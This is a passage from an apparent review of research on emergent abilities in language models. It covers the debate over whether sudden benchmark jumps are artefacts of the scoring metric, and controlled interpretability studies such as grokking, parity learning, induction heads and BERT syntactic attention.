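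Wei and colleagues anticipated the main objection, that a score giving no credit for partly correct answers may disguise steady improvement as emergence. When they measured loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks, it improved even among small models whose task scores had not changed. They thought scoring was an incomplete explanation, because many of their examples were classification tasks, where the answer is not a long sequence that must all be correct.

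### How marking can produce a jump

The objection became a worked-out theory in 2023, when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, set out how a smooth improvement turns into an apparent leap. Suppose that a model's loss per token on the correct answer falls as a power law in its size N,

ℓ(N) = (N/c)^α, with α negative.

The probability of getting a given token right is then p = e^(−ℓ), which also rises smoothly. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and the marker accepts only a perfect match. If errors at different positions are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is p^L. (Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues say, but the approximation reproduces the published curves well enough.) For an answer of ten tokens:

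| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token (nats) | Expected wrong tokens in ten | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

If answers are ten tokens long and every token must be correct, a model that improves from 80% of tokens correct to nearly 100% goes from failing most questions to passing most of them. The same arithmetic keeps scores flat at lower per-token accuracy. At 50%, the model gets a whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts, so it will most likely score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

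Applying the formula makes the improvement in a well-known example look much more gradual. On three-digit addition, models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats these scores. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, the chance of getting one digit right would be the cube root of the score, or 22%, 43% and 93%. That is a gain of about 19 percentage points per doubling of size over the first interval and 13 over the second, so the scores can be explained without a sudden jump.

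Multiple-choice marking distorts scores in a different way. The usual rule gives one mark if the model puts more probability on the right option than on any other, and none otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the mark from zero to one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the theory on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, of which four sizes were then available to outsiders. They asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact-match marking, ability on the longer answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they re-marked the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens to add, delete or change to correct the answer, the improvement became smooth. With many more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically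 as answers got longer, as expected from p^L.

This shows that the small models had some ability. It is weaker evidence that ability grew gradually, because the two largest models had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold difference, with no model in between.

Schaeffer and colleagues also looked beyond arithmetic by surveying BIG-Bench. If emergence were a property of models and tasks, it should appear under any reasonable metric, but they found signs of it under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a hand-labelled set of examples, exact match and multiple-choice scoring accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities. The sudden improvements that Google's LaMDA models had seemed to make on some tasks disappeared when the researchers re-marked those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers.

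The formula behind the first of those counts is rather crude, because its result depends mostly on how flat the scores are before the jump. It divides the range between a model family's best and worst scores by the typical step from one size to the next. A family that scored 5, 10, 20 and 90% would get 8.5, and one that scored 5, 5.5, 6 and 90% would get 170, although both gain at least 70 points at the last step. The hand-labelled examples don't depend on this formula, and they support the same conclusion.

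In their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced emergence in image models, where nobody had reported it before, by changing how they scored the results. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they instead counted only reconstructions whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, an ability to reconstruct images appeared suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters also showed a sudden jump when a set of several characters counted as correct only if every one was right.

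In their paper, Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some claimed emergent abilities are mirages produced by researchers' analyses, but allowed that language models may still have real ones. Schaeffer made a stronger claim to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, but Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought it had not fully dispelled the notion of emergence.

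Marking answers without a threshold removes one source of false jumps, but averaging the scores over many questions can still hide real ones. According to the quantization model, average edit distance would look smooth even if a model mastered carrying, place value and each column of digits in separate sudden steps. Schaeffer and colleagues called the quantization model a very interesting hypothesis and left open whether both explanations are true.

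### Tipping points in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave the most direct reply in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They suspected that model size was the wrong variable to plot scores against, since a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a larger one trained on less. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted their scores on 12 benchmarks against pretraining loss.

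Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell. The other four were made up of school and professional exam questions and mathematical word problems in the two languages. On these, every model scored at chance level until its loss reached about 2.2 nats, and scores rose as loss fell further.

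Du and colleagues then re-marked the two sets of exam questions with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer showed the same tipping point. The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, which might seem to support the mirage account, but they explain why it doesn't. With four options, a model that knows nothing and gives each a probability of one quarter has a Brier score of

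(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75,

where lower is better. A model that always bets everything on option A knows just as little and averages 1.5. A model can therefore improve its Brier score a good deal merely by becoming less confident in its guesses, and the models in the experiment did no better than 0.75 until they passed the threshold. The disappearance of a leap under the Brier score, which Schaeffer's group had reported for LaMDA, is thus ambiguous unless one also checks where guessing lies on the scale.

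These curves have a kink rather than a jump, since scores climb gradually after the tipping point. The tipping point won't always be at a loss of 2.2, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens. Much of the data came from checkpoints of single networks, which Du and colleagues saved about every 43 billion tokens, so it is evidence about changes during training as well as differences between model sizes. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small experimental models that had to recall earlier parts of a sequence. Larger models acquired the skill after fewer training examples than smaller ones, but at almost the same loss.

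This finding both supports and weakens the argument from smooth curves. Given a fixed recipe, a model's loss alone was enough to tell how well it would do on a dozen benchmarks, so loss does carry information about ability. But the loss fell smoothly through 2.2, and nothing earlier in the curve showed that this value would matter. That supports Yudkowsky's 2021 complaint about predicting new abilities from loss curves.

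Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get some warning. They too saw emergence persist on two benchmarks when they scored models by the probability of the correct answer. They described it with a bent line,

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope of the later rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. To find E before any model had reached it, they fine-tuned weaker models on the task, which means that they trained them further on examples of it. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that had only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data raised that loss further. Snell and colleagues fitted a curve to this shift, E(D) = k(log D)^a + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, a and C are constants.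 They then extrapolated back to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

On four benchmarks the method predicted the tipping point to within 0.1 nats, in some cases using models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a tenfold difference in model size if the loss is half a nat above its floor and the exponent is 0.1, the value used earlier for illustration. The task must be chosen beforehand, so the method cannot be used to predict an ability that nobody thought to test.

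The experiment also suggests that a prompted score lags behind what a model can do. A few hundred examples, far fewer than a model sees in pretraining, probably could not teach it mathematics or law from scratch. More likely they help it use knowledge it already has. If so, at least part of what an emergent ability depends on is present before the score starts to rise.

### Multiple choice: right answers and their rivals

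Many of the surviving cases come from multiple-choice tests, and two studies examined why scores on these tests behave oddly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed individual questions through each stage of scoring, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. They started with the log probability of the correct answer among everything the model could have written. They then converted it to a probability, recalculated that as a share of the total probability on the listed options, and scored whether the model picked the right one.

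The correlation between scores and training computation weakens mostly when the score starts to depend on the wrong options. On one science benchmark, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of questions. The correct answer's share of the probability among the listed options reached that level for about 40%. Converting that share to a Brier score changed little, and marking answers right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The wrong options matter because their probabilities can also rise. If the probability of the correct answer doubles from 1% to 2% while that of a wrong answer rises from 1% to 4%, the model has become better at predicting the correct answer but less likely to choose it.

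This revises the 2023 position, and Schaeffer and Koyejo co-wrote both papers. Scores can be hard to predict even without a sharp cutoff, and a continuous metric does not necessarily fix this. Forecasting the score also requires knowing how much probability particular wrong answers will receive, which the smooth trend for the correct answer does not show.

In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) found that an overall score could stay flat while performance on easy and hard questions changed. They scored 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, using a continuous measure based on the correct answer's share of the probability, and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. As scale increased, performance on the hardest group got worse before it got better, while performance on the easiest group improved, got worse,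 and then improved for good. Below the emergence threshold, the two trends roughly cancelled, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply at about the scale where the easy questions began their final improvement. Five other tasks showed the pattern to varying degrees.

One of the hard questions asks which way heat does not flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18, which is below chance. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be a good answer without the "not". Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn to answer the question as if the negation weren't there, so they do worse than chance, and later learn to account for the negation.

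Some of this pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions, which was by how well the models below the threshold had done on them. If those models share arbitrary preferences among the answer options, questions where the preferred option happens to be correct will look easy, and performance on them will seem to rise and then fall as the preference fades. For example, the easiest group includes a question about what share of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. This does not look like an easy fact, but the small models preferred the first option listed, 90%, which was correct.

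Their forecasts do better than this doubt might suggest. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold, and averaged the two extrapolations. On three benchmarks, this predicted the later rise better than the standard method, which fits one S-shaped curve to the total. It is also an example of the cancellation described in the previous section, in a benchmark score rather than the loss.

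### The luck of the starting weights

All these studies assume that a model's size, data or loss determines its score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) questioned that assumption in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. In every training run, a number called the seed sets the random starting weights and the random order of the data. Developers usually train one model at each size, so a graph of score against size shows the result of only one seed per size. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to see the whole range of outcomes.

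One task was addition, with the digits of the answer in reverse order and hints to mark their positions. The networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, depending on whether the network had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, with few runs in between. The curve for a single seed across sizes could therefore be gradual or show a sudden leap, depending on whether consecutive networks landed in the same cluster.

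Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that the share of successful runs rises with model size from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score then rises in a straight line, from 13.5% to 30.5%, 47.5%, 64.5% and 81.5%, although every run scores either 5% or 90%. The most common score jumps from 5% to 90% when successes become the majority. Zhao and colleagues found something close to this in their data. The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the average, the share of successful runs and the scores of those runs mostly changed gradually.

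The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the correct answer, so all-or-nothing marking did not cause them. They did find one abrupt change with scale. Single-layer networks never learned to handle the longer numbers, however wide they were, but at three layers some runs succeeded outright. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this minimum, so the size at which an ability appears in a single series of models can badly overstate how large a model needs to be.

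Because repeating this from scratch with large language models would cost too much, Zhao and colleagues took two small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, replaced the final attention layer and output layer with random weights, and trained them further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10% the copies split into two clusters, and above 20% they all did about as well as guessing or better. The split at 10% also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001).

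This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the clusters differed mainly in whether a model had relearned to answer in the required format. The successful cluster started at 25%, the score expected from guessing. The copies also shared almost all of their earlier training. The results show that chance can determine whether a model acquires a narrow skill, but they are weak evidence about whether it determines how a model understands law or chemistry.

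Later work extended the finding to models trained separately from the start. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examined Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that abilities arose sharply and at random points in training, even when the measure was the probability of the correct token. Larger models acquired them sooner on average. The study also provides much better evidence of an internal cause than any score does. Transplanting the activity of a small set of attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on, produced the abilities in networks that had not yet developed them.

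Random variation between training runs need not be large. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 comparison of runs found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially. Where the variation is large, an average over runs is another aggregate metric that can change smoothly when no individual model does. A developer has one model, so a smooth average over hypothetical runs is not much reassurance that this model changed smoothly.

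### The dispute in 2026, and what output scores leave open

By late 2026 the evidence gave little support to either extreme position. Barez and colleagues conclude in a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes jumps created by the metric, transitions that depend on a network's finite size, and the formation of a real mechanism. It treats a claim of emergence as incomplete unless the claim specifies the series of models, the data and the metric.

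The newest evidence also includes abilities that come and go. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used a purpose-built set of tests to track language models during pretraining and found abrupt swings in performance, which it calls mode-hopping. The swings remained when performance was measured as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, so all-or-nothing marking cannot explain them. Mode-hopping is harder to describe as simple acquisition, since a model that only added skills would not swing back. The models' performance on ten common datasets was stable throughout, so relying on standard benchmarks risks missing such swings.

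Still, nearly all the evidence in this dispute consists of scores for what models write or the probabilities they give to answers. When a jump vanishes under a better metric, the output has changed smoothly, but the mechanism behind it may not have. A network could replace a store of memorised sums with a general procedure while its accuracy on familiar sums hardly changed. (Something like this happens in grokking, where small networks start to generalise long after they have memorised their training examples.)

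A jump that appears under every metric is no more conclusive, because gradual internal changes can produce it. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly developed a tendency to continue repeated patterns and together produced a sharp transition in behaviour. A real jump may also reflect only a minor new skill. For example, a model's score on a multiple-choice exam can jump when it learns to reply with the letter of an option, without any change in what it knows about medicine or history.

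Some critics think the word "emergence" has misled people here. Krakauer and colleagues point out that in their field, complex systems, the term doesn't require an abrupt change. Fluid dynamics emerges from the motion of molecules because a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, are enough to predict what a fluid will do without following each molecule. By that standard, a sudden jump in accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. They would reserve the term for networks that succeed at a task and have formed a new, simpler internal representation that accounts for their success, and they insist that nobody can establish this from outward behaviour alone.

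In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) agrees that the dispute over metrics and loss thresholds is beside the point, but is readier to call the abilities emergent. He regards neural networks as nonlinear systems whose overall behaviour nobody can derive from the behaviour of single neurons. He cites an experiment in which changing one initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could affect the outcome as much as redrawing all the initial weights. This fits the variation between seeds. Such sensitivity to starting conditions makes training hard to predict, but it doesn't show that a network reorganises its concepts during training.

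Krakauer's requirement is more useful for the question of stranded values because it concerns representations rather than scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes from the mirage paper that researchers should look for transitions with continuous measurements of a model's internals instead of thresholds on its output. Whatever the metric, a benchmark score, like the loss, would not reveal a change in a concept if the model still gave the same answer to every test question.

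## Controlled experiments: small networks whose internal changes can be watched

To learn whether a network's workings change gradually or abruptly, researchers have to look inside it while it trains. So far they can do this thoroughly only with small networks and simple tasks. In these experiments, a network's behaviour (its loss, or its accuracy on data it has not trained on) may change sharply or smoothly, and so may the mechanism inside it. The argument from smooth curves holds only if the mechanism rarely changes sharply while behaviour changes smoothly.

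### Grokking: a sudden result from a gradual mechanism

Power, Burda and colleagues first reported grokking, the best-known sudden change in a small network, in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers to fill in missing entries in tables for operations such as division modulo 97. (Modular arithmetic wraps around, so modulo 97 the number after 96 is 0.) The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint about order or size. When trained on half the table, it answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until about step 100,000, and its accuracy there approached 100% only near step one million.

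Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens during the wait. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and found that the finished network turns addition into rotation. Imagine a clock face with 113 hours. To add 50 to 100, start at 100 and turn the hand by 50 hours, which brings it to 37. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then does three things:

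1. It converts each input into a position on a circle, a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. It combines the two positions with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

It does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the results. One circle would not separate the answers well. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is too high by eight scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. With all five circles weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output raised the loss a great deal, while removing everything except these five lowered it by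 70%.

Because they understood the mechanism, they could define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss with only the five frequencies kept in the output, so it falls as the general method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data with those five frequencies removed. It is low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network stops relying on them.

These measures divide training into three phases. During memorisation, which lasted until about epoch 1,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), training loss and excluded loss both fell, and the network did not use the five frequencies. Circuit formation lasted from then until epoch 9,400. Training loss and test loss stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, because the network was building the rotation method and increasingly relying on it. In the final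 phase, cleanup, which lasted until epoch 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. Weight decay is a routine part of training that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, so it favours solutions that need less weight. The test loss dropped suddenly only during cleanup.

The general method was therefore in place well before the network could answer new questions. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to interference from the memorised part of the network, whose noise on unfamiliar pairs drowns out the general method until that method is strong enough to compete.

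In grokking, then, behaviour changes sharply while the network's internals change mostly gradually. During cleanup, however, the old mechanism disappeared faster than the new one had grown. The total size of the weights fell sharply, and the weights quickly became concentrated on a few frequencies. Even with both progress measures, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

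The long delay in grokking depends heavily on the set-up. With enough training data, Nanda's networks showed no gap between training and test loss, although both still fell steeply after some epochs. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. They trace it to a mismatch between how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the weights. A language model that trains on most of its text only once or a few times has less chance to memorise first, so grokking is a poor guide to how often such jumps occur in practice. It is more useful as an example of one mechanism visibly taking over from another.

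### Does the takeover count as restructuring?

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking as a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding, which sounds like restructuring. The old mechanism stops playing its former role, and cleanup then removes it. The network also switches from representing numbers as unrelated symbols to representing them as points on circles. If another component had been reading the memorised answers from their old place in the network, they would no longer have been there.

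But a list of memorised sums is hardly a concept, and nothing else in this network depended on it, because the network only did addition. The rotation method also gives the same answers for the training pairs, so a rule about "pairs that add up to 37" would cover the same training examples before and after the change. The reclassification of whales, by contrast, changed which animals a rule about fish protected. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats memorising and generalising as two families of circuits inside one network, and measures each by how much it contributes to the correct answer's score. On that account, the balance between two existing mechanisms shifts, but no boundary between categories moves.

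Grokking seems best described as a change of mechanism that leaves the content unchanged. It still counts against the second step of the argument from smooth curves. Over 8,000 epochs, the network switched from one method of producing its training answers to a completely different one, while training loss and test loss both stayed flat. This is the harder of the two ways that step can fail, in which the new mechanism predicts as well as the old one and leaves no improvement to detect. The experiment supports the third step, that internal change is gradual, fairly well, since the switch took up most of the training before the jump.

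### Parity: steady progress beneath a flat loss

In grokking, a network already has one way to get its training answers right. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a parity task on which a network starts with no useful solution. The input is n bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a guess that contains two of the three correct bits predicts the label no better than one that contains none. Almost every type of network they tried showed no visible progress for a long time, and then its error fell rapidly.

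Barak and colleagues give good reasons to think that the network makes gradual progress during the plateau, rather than searching blindly until it gets lucky. A random search is more likely to end on its first guess than on any later one, yet in a million trials no network succeeded unusually early. The time a network took to succeed also depended much more on its starting weights than on which examples it saw. The researchers argue that the average gradient differs slightly between the relevant bits and the others. This difference is too small to see in a few examples, but it accumulates. The largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value therefore grows steadily during the plateau, and it distinguishes a network that is learning from one training on noise.

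They solved one idealised case exactly. The network divides the bits into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, takes a weighted sum within each block, and multiplies the sums. If every weight starts at 1, training changes only the weights on the relevant bits, and each of those grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. For k = 3 this means

dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t).

Suppose that each block has 100 bits. The 99 irrelevant ones add noise with a typical size of about 10, and the network becomes reliable only when the relevant weight clearly exceeds that. A normal approximation gives these accuracies:

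| Time t | Weight on each relevant bit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 51.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 99.9% |

Halfway through, the weight has doubled and the accuracy has barely changed. Barak and colleagues prove that for k of at least 3, the fraction of training the network spends at 49% error or more approaches 100% as the blocks get larger. The weight grows continuously, and its growth speeds up over time. Like grokking, parity combines a sharp change in behaviour with gradual internal change, but it is plainly a case of acquisition, because the network gains a skill and loses nothing.

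When the researchers used wide networks whose neurons compute a polynomial, the error fell steadily from the beginning, so the plateau is not inherent in the task. The same skill can develop smoothly or suddenly depending on the network, which is a reason not to infer what a network has learned from the shape of its learning curve.

### Induction heads: both change together

Experiments on arithmetic and bit strings leave open whether similar changes happen in networks that learn from text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found a clear case in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely when A appears again. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, marks each position with information about the token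 before it. The induction head then attends to a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there. Because this works for any A and B, the network can repeat phrases that did not appear in its training data.

Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model learns from its context by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a passage with its loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the advantage at the later position grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. For their large models, this window was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window. The total loss curve has a small bump there, the only place where it starts to fall more steeply than it did just before. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads because the mechanism needs two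 layers, had no bump and gained little from context.

So this change is visible in the total loss. That fits the bound derived from the mathematical models, since the gain is large and occurs at many positions in nearly every text. But the bump is a net effect, combining better predictions on some tokens with worse ones on others. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models got better at completing "Dursleys" after earlier mentions, but worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

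To test whether the mechanism causes the gain, Olsson and colleagues changed the design of the network. An attention head finds a position by comparing a query with a vector called a key at each position. In the "smeared key" design, each key mixes in the one before it,

new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁,

where the network learns the value of s, between 0 and 1, separately for each head. This supplies what the previous-token head normally has to provide. One-layer models then did learn from context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. Knocking out induction heads in small models also removed most of the benefit of context. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational, with as few as 15 checkpoints per model, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that some other development might cause both changes. They add that a constant score after the window does not show that the mechanism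 behind it stayed the same.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why the change comes so quickly, using a two-layer transformer and a matching game. The network was given two handwritten characters, each with a label, and then one of the characters again, and had to give its label. The labels changed at random from game to game, so the network could not memorise them. For a long time it merely chose between the two labels it was given and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99%.

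Several induction heads had formed, and their contributions added up. The strongest could reach 98% accuracy by itself, and the others together could reach about 98% without it. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one head in its second layer, the loss still fell suddenly, though later, so the sharp change did not require many slowly developing heads acting together.

The researchers found the cause of the plateau and sudden drop in loss by clamping, which means holding some of a network's activations at chosen values from the start of training while the rest of the network learns. The induction mechanism has three parts that must work together: one passes information about the previous token forward, one matches the current token to an earlier position, and one copies the label found there. The loss fell along a smooth exponential curve when the researchers supplied everything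 except the copying part, and along a nearly exponential one when they supplied everything except the matching part. The plateau and sudden drop came from learning the parts at the same time, because none of them reduces the loss much until the others work.

Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a network that must learn a product abc. Its learning is delayed because each factor's growth depends on the others, as in the deep linear networks of Saxe and colleagues. Changing the data confirmed that matching and copying are distinct parts. More kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the jump.

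In the normal run, the heads' attention to the correct label rose steeply as the loss fell. Behaviour and internals therefore both changed sharply, whereas both changed smoothly in the clamped networks. The heads' roles also shifted slightly, as the first-layer heads contributed directly to the answer early in training but not at the end. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) reports that with a richer task, the circuit forms in several phases instead of one.

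### Syntactic attention in BERT

A study of grammar comes closer to the concepts that a language model uses widely. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023; not the Chen whose group studied polygons) trained BERT, a model that fills in masked words instead of predicting the next one. In a fully trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues measured how often the heads' strongest links matched the correct grammatical ones. To test behaviour, they gave the model pairs of sentences, only one of them grammatical, and checked which one it scored as more likely.

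The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Syntactic attention rose sharply at the start of the drop and then levelled off. The grammar scores began their own sudden rise only after that. The same breaks appeared when the researchers used continuous measures of both, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. As with induction heads, the model's internal structure and its performance both changed sharply, but here the internal structure visibly changed first.

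The order alone does not prove that grammar depends on this kind of attention. Across 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, stronger syntactic attention did not go with better grammar. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training by adding a penalty for attention to grammatical neighbours, or a reward for it. After 100,000 steps the results were:

| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar score |
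|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the penalty was applied throughout training, neither sudden rise occurred. But syntactic attention also competes with something useful, since suppressing it for a short time led to a slightly lower loss. By 300,000 steps, the loss was 1.55 with or without this brief suppression. Under the penalty, the network developed another strategy from about step 6,000, which seems to rely more on the general content of distant words and less on grammatical neighbours.

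When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty after the network had adopted this alternative, the sharp rise in syntactic attention never came, and the network ended with a higher loss than one trained without the penalty. It had settled on the worse of two ways to organise its handling of language, and it did not switch during the training they observed. This is some evidence that networks do not readily restructure themselves, even when doing so would lower their loss. Lifting the penalty in the middle of the transition gave the worst results, so a developer who adjusts training at such a moment, assuming that little is changing inside the model, could damage it.

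Of the networks in these experiments, the penalised one comes closest to showing a sharp change hidden by a smooth loss. Chen and colleagues tested how well it predicted a masked word from stretches of text of different lengths. Its performance improved in a series of sudden steps, first for long stretches and then for shorter and shorter ones, while the validation loss declined smoothly. They take this as a sign that a smooth loss can conceal many transitions. The evidence is only suggestive, because the steps are improvements on particular kinds of input and not direct observations of the network's internals. In the network trained without the penalty, the loss drops visibly and the improvements seem to arrive together, though the checkpoints are too far apart to be sure that they do.

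### Stages and the local learning coefficient

The measures so far each depend on knowing what to look for, whether frequencies, repeated tokens or grammatical links. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tried a measure that requires no such knowledge. The local learning coefficient is the learning coefficient of the free-energy theory, applied to the neighbourhood of one particular set of weights, w*. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

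V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the coefficient, m is a second geometric quantity (often 1, in which case the logarithm disappears) and c is a constant. With a single weight and a loss of w², the settings within ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so V = 2ε^(1/2) and λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the valley has a flatter bottom, V = 2ε^(1/4), and λ is ¼. A weight that makes no difference to the loss adds nothing. A low value thus means that the weights can move in many ways without much effect, and a high value means that more of them have to be set precisely.

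Nobody can calculate this volume for a transformer, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They move the weights in random steps near their current values, with a bias towards low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average. Strictly, the definition applies only at a minimum of the loss, which a network in mid-training has not reached. Hoogland and colleagues report that the estimates are still stable throughout training if the samples stay close enough to the starting point.

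They plotted the estimated coefficient over training for a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, and divided the training into five stages at the plateaus, where the coefficient briefly stops changing. The model learned which token tends to follow which in the first stage, and common longer sequences in the second. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, when the model also became better at learning from context. A smaller transformer that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples also went through stages. It began with the best answer available without using the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialised in the kinds of problem in its training data. Repeating the training with other seeds gave similar divisions.

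Most of the stages coincided with changes in structure or behaviour that the researchers could identify by other means, so the coefficient does reflect something real. It is less clear that the changes are abrupt. A plateau marks a pause between two periods of change, and the change within a period may be slow. Hoogland and colleagues expect more gradual changes in larger models, which would fit the argument from smooth curves, but they have not tested this. They also identified the stages only after training, by smoothing the finished curve and looking for flat points. An observer in the middle of training could not yet tell whether a pause marked the end of a stage.

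### Forecasting a transition from its precursor

If a sharp change has a gradual or earlier cause inside the network, a developer might be able to predict it. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this for induction heads, using the previous-token head as the warning sign. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The ability to copy repeated text appeared suddenly, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning sign crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and the networks crossed it in almost the same order as they gained the ability (rank correlation 0.977).

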